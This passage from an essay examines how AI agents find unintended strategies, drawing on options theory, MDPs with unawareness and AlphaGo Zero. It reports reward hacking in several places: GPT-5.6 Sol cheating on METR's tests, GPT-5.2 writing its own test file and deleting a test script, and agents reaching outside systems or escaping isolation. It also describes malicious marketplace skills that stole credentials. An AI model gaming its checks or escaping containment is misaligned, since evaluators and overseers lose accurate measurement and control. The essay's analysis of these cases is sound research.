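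Benchmarks with planted shortcuts are also weak evidence that agents surprise their designers, since someone had to think of the shortcut to plant it. They show how readily an agent leaves the intended route when another is available. Tests built for purposes other than studying shortcuts are better evidence of surprise.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time, not the number of steps it plans ahead. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

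METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had previously tested using the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

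| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|:--|:-:|:-:|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Leaving out the cheating attempts is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and added that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR wrote that it did not change its conclusions in response.

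The figures measure different things. A successful exploit counts as a success when measuring what the model can get done by any route, but as a failure when measuring whether it can do the task as set. In the second case, the exploit may also prevent us from learning whether the model could have done the task without it.

Some of this behaviour has extended beyond test environments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached other organisations' real systems.

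### What the designers had missed

Some of these strategies combine rules that everyone knew. Others use a rule that the designers did not know existed, or change the scoring itself. These differences determine what a designer would have had to do to foresee each strategy.

| Kind of surprise | Examples | What would have revealed it |
|:--|:--|:--|
| Known rules in a new combination | Lagoon circling, baiting the enemy in *Q\*bert*, locking away the ramps | Working out more consequences of the rules |
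| An unknown rule | The *Q\*bert* bug | Examining how the environment really behaves |
| An effect on the scoring | Replacing a test file | Checking what the agent's actions can reach |

In another experiment that belongs in the first row, Baker and colleagues scattered food in the middle of a room and rewarded the hiders for keeping it from the seekers. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. As before, the seekers could not move during the preparation phase. The hiders used that time to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This surprised the designers, even though all the rules involved were in their description of the game.

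Box surfing is harder to place. Baker and colleagues wrote the movement rule, so in one sense they knew that an agent could push itself without touching the ground. But they had not realised that this would let an agent ride a box by holding it while standing on top. The choice between the first two rows depends on whether knowing the rule as code is enough, or whether they also had to know what it let agents do.

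Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that the deeper problem behind simulator bugs is that the designer's simplified picture of the environment leaves out something that the agent exploits. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They point out that a real traffic system could also contain software faults that its designers never considered.

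An agent in a sealed simulation cannot alter its own task specification, but an agent in the real world may be able to, because the specification is always stored somewhere, in a computer or in somebody's head. The boat agent, which ran in a simulation, exploited the scoring rule but could not rewrite it. Language-model agents often work in the same file system as the tests used to score them. In *SysAdmin* (2026), after failing to compile the database program SQLite, GPT-5.2 wrote its own test file for the checking script to run. In another task, it deleted the test script after 15 turns of trying to set up a server.

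```
intended   commands → working SQLite → tests pass → score

taken      commands → new test file → tests pass → score
```

An agent may affect a score without touching any file, by changing what an evaluator believes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that human evaluators rewarded for grasping an object. Using just its movement commands, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

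The distinction also helps to compare AI agents with optimisers in operations research. An optimiser that works on a complete set of equations can surprise its users only by combining known rules, because the equations contain no others. The other two kinds of surprise become possible when actions take effect in an environment that the designers have not fully described. This supports the view that an optimiser's solutions are predictable largely because they take effect within the written model, not because its decision variables are fixed.

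### One movement and everything it brings about

Philosophers have studied how movements relate to their results for much longer. In the 1960s, Arthur Danto drew attention to *basic actions*, which people do without doing something else as a means. Moving a stone is not basic when a person does it by pushing the stone. If every action required another as its means, nobody could begin to act, so some actions must be basic. The boat agent's controls play this role. It hits a target by steering, but its interface has no other action by which it steers.

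In his influential 1971 essay "Agency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* summarises, Donald Davidson argued that a person who makes one movement performs only one action, however many effects it has. Suppose someone flips a switch and thereby turns on the light, which alerts a burglar outside. On Davidson's view, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are three descriptions of one action, although only the first two describe it as something the person meant to do. Joel Feinberg had called this the *accordion effect*, because a description of what someone did can stretch to include distant consequences or shrink to the movement itself. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

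The formula for the probability of a whole course of events is divided the same way, with the agent's choices in the π terms and "the rest" in the P terms. A list of controls therefore does not limit what the agent can do with them. Flipping the same switch alerts nobody if no burglar is outside. Similarly, pressing forward can move a seeker across the floor or, if it is standing on a box, carry it on the box to a shelter.

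McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, draws the line differently from Davidson. A paralysed patient can try to move an arm and fail, McGinn points out, so the body is part of nature too, and perhaps people never do more than try. Similarly, an agent in a version of Atari that sometimes repeats the previous action chooses a joystick movement, but the environment may carry out a different one. If McGinn is right, even more of what happens depends on the environment rather than the agent.

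Davidson also held that for someone to be an agent, what they do must be intentional under some description, a view that Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes. Only his account of causes and descriptions matters here. It holds even for a thermostat, so it can be applied to the boat agent without deciding whether the agent has intentions.

A more serious difficulty is that anyone can lengthen the list of things the boat agent does by adding irrelevant details, as in "steering left on a Tuesday". Such additions wouldn't worry a designer. The philosophical point therefore shows only that the number of primitive actions doesn't limit the number of things done. To find out how many of those things differ in a way that matters, someone has to specify which results count and examine the environment, as with empowerment.

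Davidson's view makes the second step of the argument less puzzling, which is that an agent with a fixed action set never gains a new behaviour. This is true by definition if "behaviour" means a sequence of movements. But "behaviour" can also mean a thing done, such as riding a box into a shelter. In that sense the agent can learn a new behaviour, because at the start of training no seeker could do this on purpose or with any regularity.

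### Writing a program with a game controller

In *Super Mario World*, a game for the Super Nintendo console, the player uses a directional pad and a few buttons to make Mario run, jump and pick things up. In January 2014, the player known as Masterjun used these controls to make the console run other games, which is close to the limit of what a fixed set of controls can bring about. The run, documented in *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014), takes less than two and a half minutes. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014) reports that the run produced playable versions of *Pong* and *Snake* on a real console with an unmodified cartridge. All the new code went in through the controller ports.

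This is possible because a console stores both the state of a game and the instructions it is carrying out as numbers in memory. Playing the game changes some of the numbers, for example when Mario moves or collects an item. With enough precision, a player can arrange some of those numbers into a short program, and then use a fault in the game to make the console run it. That program can treat further input as instructions for a longer program.

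```
intended   buttons → Mario runs and jumps → completes level

taken      buttons → Mario runs and jumps → chosen numbers in memory
                   → fault makes console run them → new game
```

Masterjun had worked out the input in advance with an emulator, and a machine can deliver such input far faster and more exactly than a person. Adapters equivalent to eight controllers also let the console receive more input at once, so the action set was larger than one player normally has. But in 2016 another player, SethBling, put a version of *Flappy Bird* into the game by hand. According to Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game*, he used Mario's positions in a particular level to stand for pieces of code, and read each position from the on-screen coin counter. He had every move prepared in his notes and finished in under an hour, in front of a live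 audience.

Once the new game is running, the buttons no longer control Mario. The transition function has changed if the state is taken to be Mario's surroundings, but not at the level of the console, which runs whatever instructions it is directed to, as it always has. What a player can achieve with the buttons is now limited by the console's memory and speed, and by how much input the player can enter, rather than by the rules of *Super Mario World*.

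The *Q\*bert* bug and the *Flappy Bird* program both came from faults in old games, but they were found in very different ways. An algorithm that knew nothing about the console found the *Q\*bert* bug by keeping whatever scored well. To produce the *Flappy Bird* program, a similar algorithm would have to press buttons at random until a working game appeared, with no rising score to guide it. SethBling succeeded because he could predict what the console would do with each number he gave it.

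## New composite actions and newly noticed actions

An agent with a fixed action set can still gain options, in the ordinary sense of the word, in two ways. It can combine actions it already has into one unit, as when a cook starts to treat "make a white sauce" as a single step. Or it can notice an action that was always available, as when a driver finds out after a year that the car has cruise control. These pose different problems for a learner, and researchers have a separate theory of each.

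### Bundling moves into one choice

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) contains the standard definition of a composite action. It has three parts:

- an *initiation set* I, the states in which the agent may start it
- a *policy* π, which picks the primitive actions while it runs
- a *termination condition* β, which gives the probability β(s) that it stops on reaching state s

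One of the paper's examples of a composite action is opening a door. The agent can start whenever a door is present. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the action stops once the door is open.

A primitive action is an option that lasts one step. Its initiation set contains every state where the action is available, its policy always picks that action, and its termination probability β(s) is 1 in every state. An agent can therefore choose from one list that includes both primitive actions and multi-step options.

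On the Boat Race board, "lap" could be a composite action that begins at the start square, always takes the clockwise step and stops on returning to the start. "Shuttle" could be one round of the two-square loop, from the start to the top arrow and back. A lap takes eight steps and a shuttle takes two, so an agent that chooses only between them can fill the 20 steps in 14 ways, all of which earn the maximum of 10 points. An agent that chooses single moves has 1.1 trillion possible plans, most of which score badly.

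All 14 were already among the 1.1 trillion, and this holds in general. Suppose an agent follows a rule µ for choosing composite actions: it picks one, lets it run until it stops, and picks again. Sutton and colleagues call the resulting rule for single moves the *flat policy*. A rule that looked only at the current square could not mix laps with shuttles, but the flat policy can depend on the history h:

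π(a | h) = Σ over o of P(o is running | h) · π_o(a | h)

Here o ranges over the composite actions, and π_o is the policy inside o. The result is an ordinary policy, so it can supply the π terms in the formula for a whole course of events, leaving the environment's terms unchanged. Composite actions therefore make no new behaviour possible for an agent that can remember its history. They would do so only for an agent that otherwise had to act on its current square alone, because the composite action in progress would then serve as a memory.

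It follows that composite actions cannot raise the best achievable reward. If V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s using primitive actions, and V\*_O(s) is the most it can expect when it may choose only from a set O of composite actions, then

V\*_O(s) ≤ V\*(s)

The two are equal if O includes all the primitive actions.

### Four rooms

Composite actions can change how quickly an agent finds a good policy. Sutton and colleagues showed this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves as intended two-thirds of the time, and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. It also has eight built-in composite actions, two per room, one for walking to each of the room's hallways. The only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth.

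The planning method, called value iteration, starts with an estimate V₀ of how good each cell is and improves it in rounds:

Vₙ(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, o) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the reward the agent can expect while o runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o ends in s′, discounted for the time o takes. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell a round, so when the goal was in a hallway, most cells still had a value of zero after two rounds. With the hallway actions, values spread a room at a time, and the planner had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds.

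That case was favourable because some of the composite actions ended exactly at the goal. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway actions alone could not completely solve the task. A planner with both primitive and hallway actions spread values cell by cell for the first two rounds. Planning sped up once the values reached a hallway, and by the fourth round they were close to correct everywhere.

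Agents that learned by trial and error showed a similar pattern. They reached the goal much sooner with composite actions, even in the first game. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents with only hallway actions did worst in the long run. The best they could do was run back and forth between hallways and sometimes reach the goal through a random slip.

The planning result bears on the claim that inventing options is the same as having a richer world model. Sutton and colleagues supplied correct predictions of where each hallway action leads, but those predictions follow from the single-step transition function and the hallway policies. An agent that already knew every single-step probability exactly could therefore plan faster after adding the hallway actions, even though its world model, as Richens and colleagues define it, had not improved. A defender of the claim can reply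 that the hallway actions only make planning faster, because a planner that uses single moves finds a policy at least as good if it runs for enough rounds.

### Exploration, credit and cost

The corridor with 20 left-or-right moves shows how much composite actions can affect exploration. An agent that picks its moves at random has about a one in a million chance of ending 20 steps to the right. If it also has a third choice, "five steps right" (cut short if the moves run out), and picks at random among the three, that chance rises to about 1 in 15. Its chance of ending 20 steps to the left falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Whether the composite action greatly helps or seriously hinders the agent therefore depends on which end of the corridor has the reward.

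Composite actions also affect *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier choices led to a result. In the learning method that Sutton and colleagues used, an agent that starts o in state s, collects reward r over k steps and ends in s′ makes the update

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ · max over o′ of Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Q(s, o) is the agent's estimate of how well things will go after it chooses option o in state s, α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, here 0.9, is the discount for each step of delay. A ten-step walk to a hallway gets credit for what follows in one update, while the same walk made as single moves needs ten updates to pass the credit back to the first move.

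Adding composite actions can reduce or increase the computation needed for planning. It reduced the computation in the example with the goal in a hallway, because the planner compared only two hallway actions in each cell instead of four moves, and each hallway action had two possible results instead of four. Sutton and colleagues also cite work in which extra composite actions slowed planning down. Planning researchers call the effect of accumulating too many of them the *utility problem*.

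When an agent improves after gaining composite actions, the improvement may come from the way it learned them rather than from the actions themselves. Many programs learn to carry out a new composite action by *experience replay*, which means updating the agent's estimates again from saved experience. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Jong, Hester and Stone, tested the effect of replay separately. Three agents trained identically for 20 games in a four-room grid. The first then carried on as before. The second was told where the doorways were and used replay to learn a composite action for reaching each one. The third used the same amount of replay on its ordinary estimates and had no composite actions. Over 50 runs, the second agent improved markedly compared with the first, but the third improved just as much.

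In a further test, Jong and colleagues gave an agent the four correct subtasks at the start but made it learn how to perform them while learning the whole task. This agent did substantially worse than an agent with single moves. The researchers attribute this to poor exploration early in training rather than to the subtasks' changing policies.

A bad set of composite actions can also rule out the best behaviour. If the corridor agent could choose only "five steps left" and "five steps right", it could stop at only 5 of the 21 positions. Klissarov and colleagues, who cite Jong and colleagues on this point, give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. If a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail where a policy that chooses single movements could succeed.

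Letting the agent abandon a composite action partway reduces the problem. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent does at least as well if it switches whenever it estimates that switching is better. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, *MAXQ*, which divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, learned much faster than an ordinary learner. But it was designed to find a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each part is the best possible given the parts below it, though the whole may not be. The policy improved when the agent then chose afresh at every step instead of following the hierarchy.

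### Where composite actions come from

Sutton and colleagues wrote the hallway actions by hand. A program that invents its own composite actions has to decide which ones are worth having. Most early methods look for *subgoals*, states worth reaching on the way to other goals, and then learn a composite action for reaching each one. According to Jong and colleagues, these methods choose states that often occur in successful games, states that tend to precede new discoveries, or states that connect otherwise separate regions, such as doorways.

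Klissarov and colleagues sort the field by where the agent gets its information:

| Source | Examples of methods |
|:--|:--|
| The agent's own experience | Finding bottlenecks such as doorways; building composite actions that can follow one another; maximising empowerment |
| Recorded data | Inferring which skill was in use at each point; treating states that someone reached as if they had been the goal |
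| Language models and other large pretrained models | Having the model give feedback, write reward functions as code, or control the agent directly |

They point out that discovery itself takes computation and often extra practice, so it is worthwhile only if the agent uses the results for long enough. They suggest that a programmer with one small task and plenty of time might do best in assembly language, but that most large software would be infeasible without higher-level languages and libraries.

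How much composite actions help also depends on the task. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) found that in deterministic environments where reward is rare, composite actions help less when solutions are less compressible, which roughly means that they contain fewer patterns that would allow a shorter description. In the corridor with the printer, for example, "five steps right" helps a lot if the goal is to print twenty Rs, which is easy to compress. An arbitrary string of Ls and Rs may contain no sequence worth bundling.

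### Agents that write their own tools

Language-model agents can store composite actions as text or code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define such a stored procedure, which they call a *skill*, as

S = (C, π, T, R)

The condition C determines when the skill applies, π is its policy, and T is its termination condition. These match the initiation set, policy and termination condition of Sutton and colleagues. R is a new element, an interface with a name, inputs and outputs that lets the agent or another program call the skill. The policy can call other skills, so skills can be nested.

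*Skill-Pro* (2026) defines each skill's starting condition, procedure and stopping condition in ordinary language. While a skill is active, the model still produces one primitive action at a time, so the flat policy exists here too.

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds its own library of skills. Jiang and colleagues write that it attempts increasingly complex tasks, and when it succeeds at a new one, the solution becomes a candidate skill. Other systems differ in how long they keep what they write. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compares systems that use the same fixed set of tools for every problem, one that adds and removes tools as it works, and one whose model has learned to write each tool when it needs it.

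More tools do not always make an agent better. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether skills help agents, Jiang and colleagues report that curated skills raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. They attribute the loss to incorrect or overly specific rules of thumb in the self-generated skills. The four-room results were similar, in that good composite actions supplied from outside helped and learning them alongside the task hurt. But a drop of 1.3 points on one benchmark is small, and organising the tools can help. *ToolLibGen* (2025) reports that merging scattered machine-written tools into a structured library significantly improved accuracy.

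The same skill can also be more useful in one system than in another. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), its usefulness depends on how the model interprets the instructions and on the tools and controls the surrounding software provides.

An agent can also get composite actions from strangers. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace for agents and stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys on a large scale. An agent that can already read files and use the network can follow a harmful procedure without any new primitive action.

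### When a tool opens a new channel

So far, the tools have only packaged what the agent could already do. It is less obvious how to classify a tool that lets an agent send email for the first time. Jiang and colleagues offer a helpful comparison: a tool is to a skill roughly as a system call is to a library routine. A system call asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file or a network connection. A library routine is a bundle of code that has to work through those calls. This suggests asking whether the agent could have had the same effect through its old interface:

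| What happens | Could the old interface have had this effect? | New primitive action? |
|:--|:--|:-:|
| An agent writes a script that filters logs | Yes, by entering the commands each time | No |
| A developer connects an isolated agent to an email service | No | Yes |
| An agent uses a fault in its isolation to reach the network | Yes, through that same fault | No |

In the last row, a command that used to fail now works because of the agent's own earlier commands. The network was therefore within reach from the start, even if nobody knew it, though the working command can look like a new action. Similarly, the buttons in the Super Nintendo case did something new because earlier presses had changed what was in memory.

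The answer in the middle row assumes that a primitive action is a tool call. If it is a word fragment instead, the developer has changed the transition function and not the action set, because the surrounding software now turns some fragments into emails. Either way, the change, unlike the log-filtering script, lets the agent bring about results it could not before.

The case is harder when the agent persuades the developer to connect the email service. The developer is then part of the environment, and the agent's request starts a causal chain that leads to email access. By the test in the table, the agent could already reach email, although only through a person who might have refused. A designer who wants to know what an agent can affect therefore has to consider the channels it could open or ask for, as well as its listed tools.

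### Noticing an action that was available all along

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent knows its action set. Halpern, Rong and Saxena dropped this assumption in *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010). A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the usual mathematical model of an environment, consisting of states, actions, a transition function and rewards. In an MDP with unawareness, the agent initially knows and can use only some of the actions. It also has an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent had not noticed.

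The probability of a discovery is D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still to be found in the current state and t − 1 is the number of times the agent has already explored there without success. How D changes with t depends on the search. D increases if the agent eliminates possibilities as it goes, like someone feeling for the power button on a new phone. D may decrease if repeated failures suggest that there is nothing to find, as when someone looks for a mathematical proof that may not exist. D stays constant if the agent tests possibilities at random.

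Halpern and colleagues asked when an agent can learn to act *near-optimally*, which means coming as close as anyone likes to the best possible average reward, with a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes. The answer depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities when one action is missing:

Ψ(T) = D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, T)

If Ψ(T) stays bounded as T grows, and no single attempt to discover an action is certain to succeed, then no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour when a missing action could improve the reward. If Ψ(T) grows without limit, the URMAX algorithm learns to act near-optimally.

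The speed of learning depends on how fast Ψ(T) grows. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state the condition for learning in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem. It is possible exactly when there are constants m₁ > 0 and m₂ such that, for every T,

Ψ(T) ≥ m₁ ln T + m₂

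Two examples show how sharp the difference can be. In both, one action is missing. The chance of still not having found it after T tries is the product of the chances of failing each time. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), that is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Ψ(T) grows about as fast as ln T, so polynomial-time learning is possible. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², each factor is 1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and the product comes to

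(T + 2) / (2(T + 1))

This is always greater than one-half. The chances of still missing the action are:

| Tries | D = 1/(t + 1) | D = 1/(t + 1)² |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

With the faster-falling probability, an agent that has not found the action in its first hundred tries will almost certainly never find it.

In some cases between these, learning is possible in principle but takes too long in practice. The chance of still missing an action after T tries is at most e^(−Ψ(T)), and URMAX explores in each state until this bound is small enough. If Ψ(T) were ln(ln T + 1), bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take about 10⁴³ tries.

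The impossibility result holds even for a very well-informed agent. In the example with D = 1/(t + 1)², there is only one state. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing, that using it would leave the state unchanged, and what its reward would be. The agent's expected average reward still cannot exceed the midpoint between the rewards of the known and missing actions. Halpern and colleagues compare this to knowing how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be without having the proof.

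This is a difficulty for the view that inventing options only requires predicting consequences, since the agent can predict every consequence in its environment. Defenders of the view could say that a genuine world model must contain the missing action itself, while this agent has only a description of it. Acquiring the model would then include finding the action, so the view would no longer explain how agents find actions.

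The theorems are also limited because URMAX takes D as an input, so the agent has to know how hard its search is, and few real agents do. Halpern and colleagues also assume that having more undiscovered actions never makes it harder to find one. They show what can go wrong without this assumption using the example D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). In this case, an agent can find all the actions in reasonable time if it knows an upper limit on their number. Without that limit, it can never safely stop searching, because even with 9t actions left to find, it would have a 90% chance of failing t times in a row.

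### A robot that looks for its own steps

Rong and colleagues tested URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints, which had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away. A basic action set target positions for the joints. The "actions" the robot had to discover were sequences of four basic actions, each sequence lasting about half a second. A sequence counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall over.

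Only six leg joints varied, each with three positions, which gives 3⁶ = 729 basic actions and 729⁴, or about 282 billion, sequences of four actions. Rong and colleagues ran one 24-hour trial in each of three conditions. In two, the robot tested sequences at random. In the other, it had finer control of its ankles and hints from a human expert, including a ready-made way to stand up and the advice that the mirror image of a useful sequence is probably useful too.

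| | Random, 2 positions per joint | Random, 3 positions per joint | Expert hints |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Basic actions | 64 | 729 | 1,600 |
| Sequences of four | 16.8 million | 282 billion | 6.55 trillion |
| Useful sequences found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average distance per sequence | 4.3 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

Across the three trials, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the best was to move backwards. A program that played random sequences never got further than 34 centimetres. A second program, which looked for useful sequences and repeated each one, found only one gait, and it was very slow. URMAX also learned what each sequence did and used that knowledge to plan, so predicting consequences probably contributed to its success. However, with one trial per condition, luck could account for some of the differences.

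The paper is inconsistent in places. It states that the number of useful sequences rises with finer control of the joints, but for random search the number fell from 131 to 89. It also gives the best result as both 8.4 centimetres per sequence and 8.4 centimetres per second. A sequence lasts half a second, so the robot reached about half of the best walking speed known for its model if the first figure is correct, or about a quarter if the second is.

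The experiment also shows that a guarantee of polynomial time can have little practical value. With random testing, D is constant, so the robot is certain to find every useful sequence eventually. But if only one of the 282 billion sequences were useful, finding it would take about 4,500 years on average at half a second a try. The time is polynomial in the number of possible sequences, which, like the number of possible plans, grows exponentially with length. Rong and colleagues prove that if a teacher's help keeps the chance of discovery above some fixed level, the time depends on the number of useful sequences instead of the number of possible ones, but bad hints left the robot worse off than random testing did.

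The robot already had access to all its joints, but it had to learn which plans were worth keeping. Once it found such a plan, it could use it as a composite action. Many of Halpern and colleagues' examples are of this kind. For instance, a mathematician looking for a proof can already write every letter it will contain, but still has to find the right sequence.

One of their examples does involve an overlooked primitive action. Someone playing a video game for the first time may think that only the arrow keys count and not realise that the game also responds to eye movements in front of a webcam. An Atari agent can hardly make this mistake, because it picks from a numbered list of 18 actions and tries all of them early in training. A language-model agent with a command line is more like the human player. It may not check what is installed, and so never use a program that has been on its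 machine from the beginning. Running that program is an overlooked primitive action if whole commands count as primitive.

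## Finding strategies by trial, by search and by prediction

On the Boat Race board, a simple model-free learner can find the two-square loop without predicting the next square. The claim that inventing options is the same as having a richer world model assumes instead that an agent finds strategies by predicting where its actions lead.

The learner keeps one value for each move in each square, and all the values start at 0. It always picks the move with the highest value and breaks ties at random. After each move, it replaces that move's value with the reward it received plus nine-tenths of the highest value in the square where it ended up. This is the update from the four-rooms experiment with α = 1, which is safe on a board without chance. One possible run begins like this:

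1. At the start square, all four values are 0, and the agent happens to go right. It earns 2 points, so the value of going right becomes 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.
2. On the top arrow, all four values are again 0, and the agent happens to step back to the left. It loses a point, but the start square now has a move worth 2, so the value of stepping back becomes −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8.
3. At the start square, going right now has the highest value, so the agent goes right. The value rises to 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.72.
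4. On the arrow, stepping back is worth 0.8 and the three untried moves are worth 0, so the agent steps back. That value rises to −1 + 0.9 × 2.72 ≈ 1.45.

The agent never leaves the loop after that. If it had happened to step forwards from the arrow, it might have ended up in a similar loop elsewhere on the board, or walking laps. Its table doesn't record which square each move leads to, and the agent looks up the value of the next square only after arriving there.

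An evolution strategy, like the one that found the *Q\*bert* bug, needs even less, because it does not estimate the value of individual moves. A strategy spreads if a random variant of the policy happens to use it and scores well.

Such methods can build an elaborate strategy in small steps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from researchers whose programs had surprised them. In one, David Silver, a developer of the Go program AlphaGo, describes its training as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. Each one only has to improve slightly on what the program already does.

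Trial and error can find strategies that seem to require foresight. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers trained two agents independently on a repeated version, the agents always defected. When the researchers used LOLA, a method that gives each agent an explicit model of how its opponent learns, the agents arrived at tit-for-tat. In this strategy, a player cooperates first and defects only after the other player does.

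A later method, M-FOS, dropped the explicit model of the opponent. Its agents found a form of extortion, in which one player plays so that the other can gain only by letting the extortioner gain more. Theorists had described these strategies only about a decade earlier, and they were not built into M-FOS. The trained agents may have learned to model their opponents implicitly, but nobody had to supply such a model.

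### The cost of the first success

Finding a strategy by trial does require a first success, or at least a partial one. Suppose an Atari agent earns a reward only for one particular sequence of ten actions out of 18. A random try succeeds with probability 1/18¹⁰, so the agent needs on average

18¹⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹² tries

If the game instead rewards every correct step, and the agent keeps each step it has got right, it needs an average of 18 tries for each of the ten steps, or 180 in total. In general, if a reward comes after every k correct steps of an n-step sequence, the average is

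(n/k) × |A|^k

At 15 decisions a second, with every try lasting ten decisions, the difference is between two minutes and longer than recorded history:

| Correct steps needed for each reward | Average number of tries | Playing time |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 75,000 years |
| 5 | 3.8 million | 29 days |
| 2 | 1,620 | 18 minutes |
| 1 | 180 | 2 minutes |

This is why designers add intermediate rewards. Dharna and colleagues note that such rewards can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, but also replace the true objective with a proxy. The arrows in Boat Race and the targets in CoastRunners gave intermediate rewards, and the agents got stuck in loops collecting them.

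A world model can replace intermediate rewards, but only in some environments. If the ten actions open a lock and the agent can see how many it has got right so far, an agent with a correct model can work backwards from the open lock. It checks which of the 18 actions completes the last step, then which completes the step before, and so on. This takes at most 180 predictions.

If every unfinished sequence looks the same and a model predicts only whether a whole sequence opens the lock, the agent still has to go through the sequences, though it can do so in a computer instead of in the game. At a billion simulated tries a second, finding a ten-step sequence would take about an hour on average, and finding a 15-step sequence would take more than 200 years. Perfect prediction therefore makes each try faster, but someone still has to decide which sequences to try.

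### Known rules and unknown strategies

In chess and Go, the rules determine which position follows from any legal move, so a program that has the rules has a perfect world model of the board (error ε = 0). The program can't predict the opponent's choices from the rules, but the best play against a perfect opponent follows from the rules alone. Nobody has worked out that play for either game because there are too many possible continuations.

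AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the program has a neural network with two outputs for each position s:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, v estimates the current player's chance of winning, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. To choose a move, the program searches through possible continuations. At each position in the search, it follows the move a with the highest value of

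Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far. P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already followed it. The factor c is the same for every move in a position. The second term is a bonus that makes the search begin with moves to which the network assigned a high probability, and it shrinks as the search follows a move more often. After 1,600 such simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program tends to play the move it followed most.

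The program then trains the network on its own games. It adjusts θ so that p moves closer to the search's choices and v moves closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better moves to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero began training with completely random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The rules of Go already implied the knowledge it gained in training. It found corner sequences that professionals had developed over centuries, and later preferred variations that no professional had known. It learned *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

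Silver and colleagues also tested how much the search contributes by having a larger network, trained for about 40 days, play with and without it. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning. The full program had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. If the scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. This comparison understates the importance of search, because the network had learned from moves selected by the search.

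The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves and the results of their games better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

### Moves that were new to experts

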